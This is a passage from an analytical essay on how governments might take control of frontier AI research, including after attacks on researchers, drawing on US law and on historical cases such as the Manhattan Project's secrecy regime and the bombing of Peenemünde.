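Later in 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across nearly all mental work. Rivalry with China prompted the recommendation. The commission's practical suggestions would be level 4: long-term contracts for AI and data centre companies, and the highest priority rating for the goods they need. The comparison with the Manhattan Project suggests level 5.

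*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues against such a race. If one state seemed close to AI that would let it dominate the others, its rivals would have strong reason to sabotage the project, and the authors think this threat could deter every state from trying. They still want governments to track advanced chips and make companies guard their models against theft. Deliberate harm to AI projects is central to their argument, but it comes from rival states that fear losing a race, and their answer is mutual deterrence.

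In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought ask whether merging Western AGI projects would be wise, without forecasting whether it will happen. A single project would end the race among Western companies and might be more secure with a government's help. But they tentatively oppose it, mainly because it would put enormous power in very few hands.

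None of these four works makes a case for state control that depends on violence against researchers at home. A government taking control for the reasons they give would therefore not need an attack to justify itself. This doesn't prove that such violence would have no effect, since people who design policy tend to write about large strategic forces and rarely about accidents of timing.

### Legal powers and their limits

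Existing law gives a US president several partial tools for taking more control, the broadest of which is the Defense Production Act. Title I of the Act lets the government put its own orders ahead of a supplier's other orders, which officials do regularly. It also lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities, and compel companies to accept contracts. Rozenshtein reports that these wider powers are largely untested, although two administrations used them during the coronavirus pandemic to redirect medical supplies.

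For AI, the routine power to issue priority orders might matter most. A government could use a priority order for chips to move scarce computing power to a favoured programme without needing a new legal theory or changing anyone's employer.

Forcing Anthropic to change Claude would be much harder to defend. The Act does not clearly allow the government to demand something a company does not already sell, and by default the regulations let companies refuse such demands. Officials could argue that Claude without its contractual restrictions is the same product on different terms, but Anthropic could reply that it offers no such product to anyone. A Claude retrained to remove its built-in safeguards would look more clearly like a new product. Demanding that retraining might also violate the First Amendment if courts consider training choices a form of expression, a question they have not settled.

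Courts are also sceptical when officials use ambiguous wording to claim vast powers. But Rozenshtein notes that Hegseth did not need to win a case if the threat alone changed the company's behaviour. In September Trump said that the Act and other existing laws already gave him enough power over dangerous AI. The Act was due to expire in December (Phillips, 2026, *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency*).

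Export controls work faster, because the Commerce Department can impose a licence requirement on one company by letter, without public consultation. They can also apply to employees, because under the "deemed export" rule, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. Permanent residents are exempt. This is the shortest legal route to level 3, since it screens staff without requiring a new clearance system.

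The weak point in applying export rules to the June order is the definition of an export. It fits a model's weights, the billions of numbers that make up the model, because someone could copy them. But customers who use Claude over the internet never receive the weights, and export law has not traditionally covered foreigners' use of American online software. The House of Representatives passed a bill in January to cover such use, which suggests that many members doubted the existing law was enough. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog calls the export rules a strained fit for the June order, and adds that in May 2025 the government withdrew the rule that would have put model weights on the control list.

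AI differs most from nuclear weapons in how the law treats secrecy. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about the design of nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, even if that person is a private citizen. Congress has passed no such law for AI. Ordinary classification covers only information that the government owns, produces or controls, so it doesn't cover a laboratory's own discoveries unless the company accepts secret government work. The government could therefore bring part of a laboratory under level 3 rules by contract, but it would need a new statute to classify the whole field.

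That statute would raise a First Amendment problem, because courts very rarely allow the government to forbid publication in advance. The closest test came in 1979, when a judge stopped *The Progressive*, a magazine, from printing an article about how hydrogen bombs work. The government dropped the case after similar material appeared elsewhere, so no higher court decided whether the nuclear secrecy rule is constitutional. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, notes that it is unclear whether a model's weights count as speech, and recommends building speech protections into any licensing system regardless. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, writes that recent Supreme Court rulings leave the federal government only a narrow path to regulating models whose weights anyone can download.

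Outright seizure faces the highest barriers. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not take over the steel mills to prevent a strike, even during the Korean War, because Congress had not authorized it. Even if Congress authorized a seizure, the Fifth Amendment would require the government to pay fair compensation. Nationalizing Anthropic alone would be extremely expensive at the value it hoped to reach on the stock market. Directing a company through contracts, priorities and threats costs far less, which makes level 4 much more likely than full state ownership.

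### Whether an attack could tip the balance

An attack on AI researchers could give a government the authority and public support it lacks for controls it already wants. Conner wants Congress to write clear rules for restricting AI models, and members had introduced at least two bills on the subject by August. A killing might persuade legislators to pass a stalled bill, and officials could add secrecy or staff vetting requirements to it, citing the need to protect researchers. The June order to Anthropic shows that this administration will act on disputed evidence and without publishing its legal basis, so it would not need a very good reason to impose new controls.

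The same episode can also be read as evidence that the administration did not need violence as a reason to act, since it was willing to switch off a leading model over a contested jailbreak. It could have cited the April attack, which had a famous victim and signs of a political motive, but it did not do so in any of the measures that followed. Those measures, such as testing models for hacking skills and limiting their first customers, would not have protected Altman anyway, whereas arresting a suspect does make the people who build the models safer.

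States would therefore probably respond to attacks like those of 2026 with ordinary policing rather than control of frontier AI. Control becomes more likely if police repeatedly fail, or if investigators find that a foreign government or an employee was involved. Even then, posting guards would be a cheaper first response than vetting everyone.

The effect of an attack also depends on how close a government already is to taking control. If officials are about to do so because of what the models can do, an attack might bring the announcement forward by a few weeks. If they don't want control, they can leave the matter to prosecutors. An attack could make a large difference only when officials have a plan but face an obstacle that public anger might remove. The United States may have been in that position in late 2026, with an unpublished framework, bills before Congress and a president who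 had just told the companies to police themselves.

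## The Manhattan Project under army security

People who want a government AI project often cite the Manhattan Project as a model. Nobody had attacked the scientists when the US Army took control of atomic bomb research in 1942. Officials acted because the country was at war and they feared that Germany would build a bomb first. The project is therefore a useful baseline for how level 5 control affects staffing and pace when it isn't a response to violence against researchers.

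### The physicists' own censorship

The physicists doing the research were the first to restrict it. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian who had fled Nazi persecution, had wondered since 1933 whether atoms could be made to break up in a chain reaction, each one causing others to break up. By 1935 he was urging physicists in a few countries to share dangerous results only with each other. According to the historian Spencer Weart's *Scientists with a secret*, leading British physicists thought the reaction was unworkable and the secrecy was alien to science.

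The discovery in late 1938 that uranium atoms can split, a process called fission, made Szilard's fear more realistic. He asked Enrico Fermi, an Italian refugee at Columbia University, to keep fission research quiet, and Fermi replied, "Nuts!" In March 1939 their experiments showed that fission releases neutrons, which could split more atoms. Fermi then reluctantly agreed to delay publication. A laboratory in Washington and leading physicists in Britain promised to cooperate, but Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris refused. The group had already published a first result, doubted that everyone would keep such a pact, and had probably seen a mistaken press report that Americans had beaten them to it. In April they published an estimate of how many neutrons each fission releases, which prompted scientists in Britain and Germany to alert their governments.

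A second attempt in 1940 succeeded, again without the government's help. When Szilard asked the official uranium committee to act, only an admiral answered, suggesting that the physicists censor themselves. Szilard held back a paper of his own on reactor design. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to withhold the finding that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, but he gave way when a senior colleague asked too. The finding meant that ordinary carbon could slow neutrons in a reactor. German scientists wrongly concluded from their own experiments that it could not, and relied instead on a rare form of hydrogen that they never got enough of. Weart thinks publishing the finding might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

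In June 1940 two physicists at Berkeley published work that pointed towards plutonium, a possible bomb material, without noticing the connection. Scientists as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, then persuaded journal editors to send him papers on uranium before printing them, and his committee passed the sensitive ones to a limited circle of researchers. This kept results from foreign readers while barely hindering the Americans who needed them. Most of the later complaints about secrecy concerned rules that stopped people inside the programme from talking to one another.

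### The army takes over

The government also imposed secrecy before the army took over. In June 1940 the uranium committee became part of the National Defense Research Committee, a federal body that organised military science. It required security clearances, secrecy markings and strict compartmentalization, according to the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*. Universities still employed most of the scientists, so this was level 3 control, two years before the programme reached level 5.

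The work was still small. Atomic Archive's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)* records that the government first transferred $6,000, for materials. Edward Condon, a Westinghouse physicist who joined the uranium committee in 1941, remembered very little progress in the year before he joined. He told Charles Weiner in a 1968 interview, *Edward Condon*, that the committee met to recommend a major project only a day or two before the attack on Pearl Harbor. He did not know how President Roosevelt would have received the advice if the country had stayed at peace.

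The programme's leaders decided in early 1942 to hand its administration to the army, partly because they thought soldiers would enforce secrecy best. They wanted to keep the work secret from Germany, which might otherwise speed up its own or send saboteurs. The programme was also about to outgrow its civilian managers, since it needed huge factories and tens of thousands of workers. General Leslie Groves, an army engineer, took command that September. *Roosevelt's letter to Groves* (1943) discusses the unusual restrictions on the scientists in the context of what the enemy might be planning.

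Security officers investigated suspicious breakdowns throughout the war but never established that enemy agents had caused any of them. The army's whole system of guards, vetting and secrecy was therefore a response to an expected danger.

### How compartmentalization worked

Under Groves's rules, managers put people in small teams and forbade them to inspect or discuss other teams' work. The army extended this compartmentalization from laboratories to factories. Engineers divided blueprints so that no one person could learn much about a plant, and buyers split orders for raw materials among several suppliers to hide what the materials were for. Officials gave workers at one uranium plant a plausible but false explanation of what they were making.

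Scientists at different sites generally needed a written agreement before they could compare results. In June 1943 Groves negotiated one between the two laboratories whose work overlapped most. Arthur Compton directed the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, which studied how to make plutonium, and J. Robert Oppenheimer directed Los Alamos in New Mexico, which designed the bomb. The three men listed what information the laboratories could exchange and named the people who could share it. They excluded information about production reactors, weapons and timetables, although Los Alamos could hardly plan its work without knowing when plutonium would arrive. Oppenheimer or a designated group leader had to travel to Chicago to discuss the most sensitive matters. Groves's scientific adviser worried that these terms were too strict.

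Los Alamos was much freer inside its fence. Thorpe and Shapin (2000) explain in *Who Was J. Robert Oppenheimer?* that the laboratory was a response to the problems of scattered research. In the summer of 1942, the physicist John Manley had to travel constantly between universities that were each doing part of the bomb research and bring their results back to Oppenheimer's group in Berkeley. Manley, Oppenheimer and their superiors decided this was a poor way to run the project and recommended a single site. Once the scientists lived together on a remote plateau, with soldiers at the gate and censors reading their letters, it was less risky to let them talk to each other.

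Scientists at Los Alamos shared their work mainly at a weekly colloquium, where they heard reports from different parts of the laboratory and suggested solutions to problems outside their own fields. Groves complained that the speakers discussed too much of the overall project. Oppenheimer replied that the meetings were good for morale, and the two men compromised by admitting scientists but not technicians. Many who worked there later remembered Los Alamos as the freest place they had ever done science. Staff in Chicago had fewer people to talk to and more forms to fill in, so they were probably less likely to describe their laboratory that way.

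### The dropped plan for military commissions

Groves at first wanted the Los Alamos scientists to serve as army officers. Oppenheimer liked the idea and even took the medical examination for enlistment. But on 30 January 1943 he met several physicists in New York whose help he needed, among them Isidor Rabi and Robert Bacher, who were developing radar at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Bacher recalled that they were horrified to learn of the plan, according to Seidel (1993) in *"Military laboratory" evolves into academic outpost*.

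Rabi and Bacher had worked with the armed forces and expected a military hierarchy to damage the research. They thought scientists would find it hard to tell a superior officer that he was wrong, friction between soldiers and civilians would hurt morale, and a single order from above could end the laboratory's scientific independence. Both men threatened to have nothing to do with a military laboratory. Oppenheimer warned James Conant, the chemist who helped oversee the programme, that people who had already agreed to come might change their minds.

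Groves and Conant (1943) set out the compromise in *Groves-Conant Letter to Oppenheimer*, dated 25 February. They promised that the laboratory would be strictly civilian during its early research. Commissioned officers would take over the scientific work when it became more dangerous, no sooner than January 1944, but nobody hired as a civilian would have to accept a commission. Bacher took the job and simultaneously submitted his resignation, effective the day the laboratory became military, and Groves never raised the matter again.

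The physicists won because Groves needed them and they had other important war work to do, so the army had to bargain with them despite its wartime powers. It had less need to bargain with junior staff. By May 1945 the laboratory employed just over 2,200 people, about half of them soldiers whom the army had assigned there because they had technical training. Even these soldiers escaped much of ordinary army life. Their commander abolished morning reveille, and the head of explosives research blocked a plan to put young officers in charge of them, arguing that divided authority would slow the work.

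Oppenheimer still recruited only 15 of the 33 physicists he sought, Seidel reports. The shortfall cannot all be blamed on military control, because other employers were part of the reason. Harvard kept one physicist, and the Berkeley laboratory would not release another. Radar projects had started earlier and had already hired many of the best experimenters. Rabi himself stayed with radar and helped Los Alamos only as a visiting consultant, partly because he did not want three centuries of physics to culminate in a weapon.

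### Clearances, refugees and Oppenheimer's guards

Refugees had pressed for a bomb programme from the start. Szilard, Edward Teller and Eugene Wigner felt a duty to warn Americans that Germany might get there first, according to the Department of Energy's *Manhattan Project 2010*. Officials could not easily exclude people like them, though Condon recalled that early American secrecy kept out almost all foreigners not already settled in the country. Britain, by contrast, had given much of its bomb research to refugees while its own physicists worked on radar. After Roosevelt and Winston Churchill agreed to cooperate in August 1943, British teams that included some of those refugees joined the American programme.

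Groves accepted risky people when he thought they would speed up the work. The most important was Oppenheimer, who had given money to Communist causes and whose wife and brother had once belonged to the Communist Party. On 29 June 1943 an army counterintelligence officer, Boris Pash, reported that Oppenheimer might still be connected with the party. Pash suggested replacing him or training a successor, but preferred to warn him and keep him under control. In July Groves ordered his staff to clear Oppenheimer "without delay", regardless of the information they had about him.

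Pash had also proposed two bodyguards, who would both protect Oppenheimer from enemy agents and report on him. On 29 July Groves (1943), in *Oppenheimer's Travel Guidance*, asked Oppenheimer to stop flying, avoid long drives and take a guard when driving around town, though he admitted that this might be burdensome. Accidents worried Groves at least as much as violence did, and he wrote that the time saved by flying was "not worth the risk". The project's counterintelligence agents almost continuously accompanied Oppenheimer, Fermi, Compton and Ernest Lawrence, the head of the Berkeley laboratory.

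These were nominally level 2 measures, but a guard who reports to security officers also tells them whom a scientist meets. A government that offered AI researchers bodyguards could learn the same things about their private lives without writing any vetting rules.

The vetting missed the people who did the most damage. Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee in the British team, gave the Soviet Union much of what he learned about the bomb at Los Alamos. At least two Americans there, Theodore Hall and David Greenglass, also spied. Wellerstein (2015) writes in *Why spy?* that Groves's security forces tapped telephones and opened letters but did not catch a single spy at the laboratory. They had more success in Berkeley and Chicago, where they got several suspects dismissed.

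Most security work was less dramatic. The project opened more than 1,500 investigations into leaks, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"* (2014). Investigators usually found carelessness or ignorance, and only about a hundred of the project's security cases involved espionage. Secrecy kept the programme from Germany, as far as anyone has discovered, but the Soviet Union infiltrated it through cleared employees.

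### Who left

Condon came to Los Alamos as Oppenheimer's deputy and left in the spring of 1943 after about a month. In his resignation letter he said he found the security policy "morbidly depressing" and compared the work to doing a hard job "with three hands tied behind your back". Twenty-five years later he gave Weiner a much longer list of reasons. Westinghouse wanted him back for its radar work, and he disliked Groves's wish to put scientists in the army. Los Alamos was short of water and power and had no high school for his daughter. He also understood that Groves meant to keep everyone inside the fence until six months after the war. He could not say which reason was decisive.

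Secrecy was therefore a less clear-cut cause of Condon's departure than the letter suggests. He also soon returned to the programme. By the autumn of 1943 he was running the theory group at Lawrence's laboratory in Berkeley, which was developing a way to separate the uranium needed for a bomb, and he worked there under the same army command until early 1945. Los Alamos also lost Felix Bloch, another senior physicist, to radar research.

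Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the British team, left the programme. He had joined because he feared a German bomb. He asked to go home in late 1944, when it had become clear that Germany would not have one. He was the only project scientist to leave on moral grounds, according to a blog on the history of Pugwash, the disarmament movement he later helped to found (*Rotblat* (2009)). American security officers showed his superior a thick file that accused him of spying. They eventually let him leave but forbade him to tell colleagues why, and a box of his belongings vanished on the journey.

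Only one scientist out of so many resigned on moral grounds, which seems very few, but the gag on Rotblat makes the number hard to interpret. Scientists who shared his doubts could not learn that he had acted on them. Secrecy may have kept people at work by stopping them from finding out that they agreed with each other.

Officials also used security against people who stayed. In July 1945, while Szilard was collecting signatures on a petition about the use of the bomb, Groves wrote to Churchill's science adviser to ask about his 1943 conversation with Szilard. *Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard, July 4, 1945* shows that Groves was looking for evidence that Szilard had revealed secrets. The LessWrong post against violence predicted that internal critics would face criminal liability if governments secured AI research. Groves at least tried to hold one of his own critics liable, and it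 did not take an attack on a scientist to prompt him.

The largest loss of staff came after Japan surrendered. Los Alamos shrank from a wartime peak of roughly 3,000 employees to about 1,000 within a year or so. The army discharged its technical soldiers, and professors went back to their universities. Bacher, for example, returned to Cornell University in January 1946, according to Caltech's *Robert F. Bacher*. Most of those who left had joined for the duration of the war, so the decline does not show that they were escaping from secrecy.

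### What made the programme fast, and what secrecy cost

The project tested a bomb in July 1945, less than three years after Groves took command. Money and priority explain much of that speed. The programme's first grant was $6,000, but its leaders later expected to need at least $600 million for the budget year 1945. The president gave it the highest priority in the country, which helped it obtain materials and workers that other war projects also wanted. The project could build several kinds of uranium plant at once without waiting to learn which worked best.

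*Groves and the Scientists* (Goldberg, 1995) adds that the famous scientists' work was only one of many critical parts of the project. Even a perfect bomb design would have been useless until the factories had made enough uranium or plutonium. If the factories needed another year, a week lost because two physicists could not talk would not necessarily have delayed the bomb, but a blocked conversation about how to build the factories could have.

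Szilard believed that this second kind of delay had happened, and he is the only participant known for estimating its length. He told Congress after the war that secrecy had stopped American scientists from realising that they could produce enough of the rare form of uranium for a bomb. Without that secrecy, he said, "We could have had it eighteen months earlier." Physicists in Britain had worked out in the spring of 1940 that such a bomb was feasible. Most of the delay Szilard described must have come before the army took over, so it counts against the government's earlier level 3 rules more than against military custody. He also testified after a long, bitter quarrel with Groves, and nobody can check how quickly officials in a country at peace would have acted on the idea.

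A smaller case at Berkeley is easier to trace. Security officers distrusted Rossi Lomanitz, a young theorist who knew people trying to organise a union at the laboratory, and got the army to draft him. He had worked out how to shape the magnetic fields that separated the uranium, but left little more than rough notes. Condon, who arrived a few weeks later, told Weiner that he had to reconstruct the theory from scratch. Condon knew of nothing worse than minor indiscretions by Lomanitz and his friends. He may have been biased, since he was defending people whom Congress later persecuted and had suffered from similar accusations, but he knew firsthand how much work it took to redo the theory.

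Secrecy slowed routine work as well. Los Alamos staff could not contact suppliers directly and had to send orders by teleprinter to an office in Los Angeles. British scientists who visited in late 1942 thought compartmentalization had already made efficient work impossible. They then discovered that Americans used it as an excuse to tell them nothing, and the two governments took months to settle the resulting dispute.

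Groves thought the opposite, arguing that compartmentalization "greatly improved overall efficiency" because it made people concentrate on their own jobs instead of satisfying their curiosity. That might be true of factory workers with fixed tasks, but it is much less convincing for researchers, who often do not know which facts will matter. Groves himself tolerated the colloquium at Los Alamos, where the research was hardest. In the summer of 1944 the laboratory learned that its simplest bomb design would not work with plutonium, and it moved people from several divisions onto a different design. People who already knew something about each other's problems could presumably make that change faster.

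James Franck, a German-born physicist in the Chicago laboratory, gave perhaps the fairest contemporary judgement. In September 1945 he conceded that the army had needed to be unrelenting about secrecy, but said it had paid a "stiff price" in wasted talent and lost time. With the same money, priority and sense of danger, the programme would probably have gone faster if there had been fewer barriers between its laboratories. It went much faster under army control than it had before, but the army brought the money and the barriers at the same time, so the overall speed is weak evidence of the effect of security.

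### Arzamas-16

The Soviet Union set up its own bomb laboratory in 1946 in Sarov, a monastery town about 400 kilometres east of Moscow. Officials later code-named the town Arzamas-16, fenced it off and removed it from maps. Like Los Alamos, it brought scientists together in isolation, but they lived there on very different terms.

Residents received better food, housing and pay than most Soviet citizens, while much of the country was hungry and in ruins. In return, they gave up much of their freedom to leave. In the early years they needed special permission to go outside the zone even for a holiday, and scientists could not freely resign. Prisoners did much of the construction. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, worked there from 1950 until 1968, when the authorities barred him from secret work after he published an essay calling for intellectual freedom.

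Low attrition in a closed city is very little evidence of what its staff wanted, because privileges and compulsion both keep people there and resignation counts cannot separate the two. By contrast, Condon could leave the Manhattan Project and return to Westinghouse, and even Rotblat, whom officials suspected of treason, could go home to Liverpool. The speed of the Soviet work is also hard to interpret. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, three years after the laboratory opened, but it had the whole state's resources behind it and a description of the American design from Fuchs.

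### What a private industry at peace would lack

The Manhattan Project's staff accepted army rules because they expected the rules to end with the war and most believed they were racing Hitler. Rotblat left when he stopped believing this, and most of his colleagues left within months of victory. AI researchers disagree about whether they are in a comparable race, and nobody could promise them an end date for the restrictions.

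The army also had conscription, which supplied about half the workforce at Los Alamos and gave security officers somewhere to send people they distrusted. Scientists who wanted to stay out of uniform depended on official deferments. In peacetime, a company has to hire its engineers, and those it dismisses can join a competitor or start one. The physicists who defeated the plan to make them army officers also had outside offers, but from other laboratories serving the same war. A discontented AI researcher can leave for work that does not serve the government's aims.

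Fission was easier to keep secret in 1940 than AI would be now, because a few dozen physicists could withhold several crucial measurements before most of the world understood their importance. In 1943 the government asked American editors not to mention atomic energy or uranium, and nearly all of them complied. Companies have sold AI to the public for years, and much of the knowledge behind it is already published or known to people abroad. New rules could protect a company's latest methods and model weights, but they could not hide the whole field as fission research was hidden.

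A government also could not repeat the jump in funding from $6,000 to hundreds of millions of dollars, because investors already give the leading AI companies enormous sums. It could still offer the companies one advantage, priority for chips.

Groves could also overrule his own security officers, because he was responsible for both finishing the bomb and protecting it. He later wrote that no agency responsible only for military security would have cleared Oppenheimer. An ordinary clearance office gets blamed for clearing a spy but seldom for rejecting a scientist. If such an office vetted AI researchers, it would probably reject some of the people the work most needed.

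## German rocket engineers after the bombing of Peenemünde

Peenemünde was the German army's secret rocket base on the Baltic island of Usedom. Its engineers developed the V-2, the first large ballistic missile, to carry a one-tonne warhead about 270 kilometres. General Walter Dornberger ran the programme, and Wernher von Braun led the technical work. On the night of 17 to 18 August 1943 nearly 600 British bombers attacked the base, aiming to kill the engineers as well as destroy the buildings.

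The army had run Peenemünde since it opened in 1937, so the programme was already under state control (level 5) long before the attack. Both the army and its rivals tried to use the raid to change which part of the state was in charge.

### The dead

The raid killed roughly 700 people, most of them forced labourers. Stray bombs fell on the Trassenheide camp, where the Germans kept more than 3,000 foreign workers behind barbed wire. *Engineering Consent* (Petersen, 2005), a history of the programme's staff, estimates that 500 to 600 of these workers died. The camp had no shelters, and the workers who got out never reached the trenches beyond the fence. On the estate where the engineers lived, 178 of nearly 4,000 residents died.

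Most of the leading engineers survived. Walter Thiel, the head of engine development, died with his family, and Petersen considers him the only irreplaceable loss. Erich Walther, a chief engineer at the rocket factory, also died. Thiel might have left anyway. He had threatened that spring to quit and teach at a university because he was furious about the production schedule the Armaments Ministry had imposed, and Dornberger thought he was sincere.

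### Production moves underground

Less than a week after the raid, Heinrich Himmler persuaded Hitler to move V-2 production to a bombproof site. Himmler headed the SS, the Nazi Party's armed organisation, which ran the concentration camps. He proposed staffing the new factory with prisoners, who could not reveal its secrets because they had no contact with the outside world. Allied bombers had already damaged the missile's two other assembly sites that summer without knowing the sites' purpose, so Hitler was reacting to several raids, of which Peenemünde was the largest.

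Hitler also wanted to move development work to an SS camp in occupied Poland, but the engineers resisted. At a meeting chaired by von Braun on 25 August, they decided that most of it had to stay near Peenemünde, and only the launch tests went to Poland. But they readily gave up production. Arthur Rudolph, who ran the Peenemünde factory, wanted to go further than Hitler by housing the civilian staff underground too.

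The new factory, called Mittelwerk, was in tunnels in the Harz mountains of central Germany. The first 107 prisoners arrived ten days after the raid. Hans Kammler, an SS general and civil engineer who had worked on the gas chambers at Auschwitz-Birkenau and Majdanek, directed the construction. Prisoners enlarged the tunnels with explosives and hand tools, and slept in them amid the dust and noise. Of the 17,000 people the SS sent there by March 1944, about 6,000 died. By the end of the war, perhaps 20,000 prisoners had died in the whole camp complex.

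Many of the engineers moved too. In November Albert Speer, the armaments minister, ordered Peenemünde to give up at least a fifth of its skilled staff, or about 1,145 people. More than 700 had left by mid-December, including over 200 engineers, technicians and craftsmen. They found much tighter security at Mittelwerk, where the Gestapo, the secret police, had a strong presence and the head of security reported to Kammler. Someone who had worked at both sites recalled that secrecy in the tunnels was taken "ad absurdum".

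### What Himmler had tried before the raid

The attack on technical staff led within days to more secrecy and more power for the SS, but this supports the backfire argument less strongly than it appears to, because Himmler's interest in the programme was older than the raid. He visited Peenemünde in December 1942, and Dornberger then courted him, hoping for another meeting with Hitler. In the spring of 1943 Himmler accused the base's commander, Leo Zanssen, of belonging to an anti-Nazi Catholic group and forced him out. Dornberger eventually cleared Zanssen's name, and Himmler backed down. In May Himmler ordered SS guard posts on the approach to the base, according to the military history website Weapons and Warfare.

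The programme's managers had also asked for concentration camp labour before the raid. In April 1943 Rudolph toured an aircraft factory that used prisoners and recommended the same for the V-2. One of his reasons was secrecy, because foreign labourers could go home on leave and prisoners could not. The first 200 prisoners arrived at Peenemünde in June. Michael Neufeld, in *Hitler, the V-2, and the Battle for Priority, 1939-1943*, stresses that the SS did not force prisoner labour on the programme after the move, contrary to what the engineers' admirers later suggested.

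The bombing weakened resistance to Himmler's existing plan to take over the rocket programme. He had failed to get control by attacking Zanssen, but after the August raid the army needed tunnels and people to dig them, and he could supply both. Dornberger's office also tried to exploit the bombing. On 23 August it proposed that Dornberger alone should run the programme, arguing that the new danger called for "the strictest military leadership".

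Himmler gained less control than he wanted. The company that ran Mittelwerk belonged to Speer's ministry, and civilian managers set its policy. In May 1944 Speer confirmed that the army was responsible for development and his own ministry for production, which left the SS to build the sites and supply the labour.

The bombing made the SS an indispensable contractor for the rocket programme, but the SS took command only after a group of army officers tried to kill Hitler in July 1944. The plot's failure discredited the army and enlarged Himmler's authority over it, and Kammler then took charge of the V-2, as Neufeld explained in an interview with the National WWII Museum. *Rocket and the Reich*, Publishers Weekly's review of Neufeld's book, refers to Himmler's "ultimate domination" of the programme.

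### Von Braun's arrest

In February 1944 Himmler offered von Braun SS resources to speed up work on the missile. Von Braun, himself an SS major, declined. In late March the Gestapo arrested him, his brother Magnus and two colleagues, Klaus Riedel and Helmut Gröttrup, for allegedly saying that their main aim was to build a spaceship rather than a weapon. They spent about two weeks in jail while Dornberger lobbied for their release, and Speer probably got them out.

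The surviving documents are incomplete, so the link between the refusal and the arrest is Neufeld's reconstruction, though a plausible one. Neither the charge nor the quarrel had anything to do with the bombing seven months earlier, so the arrest was part of a struggle for control that had begun before the raid. It also shows that engineers can be in danger from their own state's security service, which bodyguards do not prevent. The service had locked up the programme's most important engineer, and his colleagues learned that it could do the same to them.

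### How long the raid delayed the V-2

Estimates of the delay run from almost nothing to about two months. Joseph Goebbels, the propaganda minister, wrote in 1943 of a delay of six to eight weeks. Dornberger put it at four to six weeks, and many later writers repeated his figure, although it was only his impression. The official British historians Charles Webster and Noble Frankland concluded in 1961 that the raids on Peenemünde and other sites might have delayed the missile by two months. They reasoned that moving production and testing must have slowed the work of fixing the missile's faults, and that the deaths of Thiel and Walther might have slowed it further.

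The United States Strategic Bombing Survey, an official American study published in 1945, called the raid "not effective". Its investigators could not inspect Peenemünde, which Soviet forces had occupied, so this verdict is weaker than its official status suggests. In 2006 the historian Adam Tooze judged the raid highly successful because moving the production of 12,000 missiles was an enormous task. But he was measuring the effort Germany needed to move production, which could be large even if the raid did not delay the weapon much.

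Neufeld attributes most of the delay to the difficulty of the technology. In his account, the Peenemünde factory was almost ready to start production in August 1943, but the missile was not. British analysts had suspected this before the raid. Air Scientific Intelligence (1943) reported in June that the Germans' main trouble was controlling the rocket in flight, and that their engineers would probably prefer to wait until at least the following year. Test launches in Poland that winter showed that the missiles tended to break up as they fell back through the atmosphere. The engineers did not solve this problem until late 1944. Germany fired its first V-2s at London and Paris in September of that year.

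The factory therefore could not have made good use of much of the time it lost. Mittelwerk finished its first missiles on New Year's Eve, and they were so faulty that they were sent back almost immediately. An undisturbed factory at Peenemünde would have produced defective missiles sooner, which could have helped a little by allowing more tests. Test launches resumed on 6 October, seven weeks after the raid, so a delay of one or two months is believable.

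None of these estimates separates the effect of losing people from the effect of the move, but the engineering evidence suggests that losing people mattered less. Thiel worked on engines, but the fault that delayed the missile in 1944 was in its outer skin, which tore away after heat weakened it. His death may still have hurt engine development. The V-2's engine used eighteen small fuel injectors because the engineers had run out of time to develop a single large one, and nobody was better placed than Thiel to improve the design. Even so, most of any two-month delay probably came from moving machinery, staff and test sites.

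Measured against the official schedule, the delay was much longer, and the raid cannot explain all of it. In April 1943 Gerhard Degenkolb, the ministry official in charge of production, demanded 900 missiles a month by December. Mittelwerk made 253 in May 1944, and from September it usually made 600 to 700 a month. Petersen calls Degenkolb's plan a fantasy because it ignored shortages of materials and the state of the missile. Neufeld estimates that quarrels within the government over the programme's priority earlier in the war had delayed it by a few months at most, and the raid, the largest attack on the engineers, may have delayed it no longer than that.

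### Whether the engineers could leave

The raid frightened the staff, but the large staff movements Petersen traces afterwards were transfers to other parts of the programme. Families left the ruined estate for nearby villages, and everyone took air raid warnings seriously from then on. Siegfried Winter, a scientist at the base, remembered realising that the English had just dropped on him exactly what he spent his days preparing for them, but he said that "life took over as normal the next morning."

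Petersen argues that the engineers stayed mainly because they wanted to. They had interesting work, comfortable homes and a strong belief that they were defending their country, and many of those who moved to Mittelwerk got large pay rises. They could also object. They complained angrily about Degenkolb's schedule, and Thiel threatened to resign and was not punished. Petersen found no comparable protest about slave labour, and he takes that silence as consent.

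The staff also worked under compulsion. From late 1941 the army had used a special unit to bring engineers and craftsmen back from the front. Its members were still soldiers, so leaving Peenemünde would presumably have meant returning to the fighting. Speer moved civilians between sites by decree. After von Braun's arrest, even careless talk about space travel could look dangerous.

Petersen is most convincing about the engineers' effort, because they kept proposing improvements and entirely new weapons until the last months of the war, far more than they needed to do to avoid punishment. His interpretation of their silence is less convincing, because people who fear informers do not put their objections in writing. Low attrition among the engineers is as hard to interpret as it was at Arzamas-16.

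### A dictatorship at war

Germany could move the factory so quickly because the SS was willing to work prisoners to death. The first missiles were finished only four months after the first prisoners arrived in the tunnels. Himmler also had to persuade only Hitler. No legislature had to approve the new arrangements and no court could stop them, so an official who lost an argument in the spring could win it in August by approaching Hitler at the right moment.

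The war also gave engineers less reason to quit out of fear. An engineer who left Peenemünde would still have faced the bombing of German cities, and he might have been sent to the front. Staying in a dispersed or underground programme could well have been safer. A threatened AI researcher could usually escape most of the danger by resigning, as could the German rocket engineers who later took jobs in Egypt.

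## German rocket engineers in Egypt

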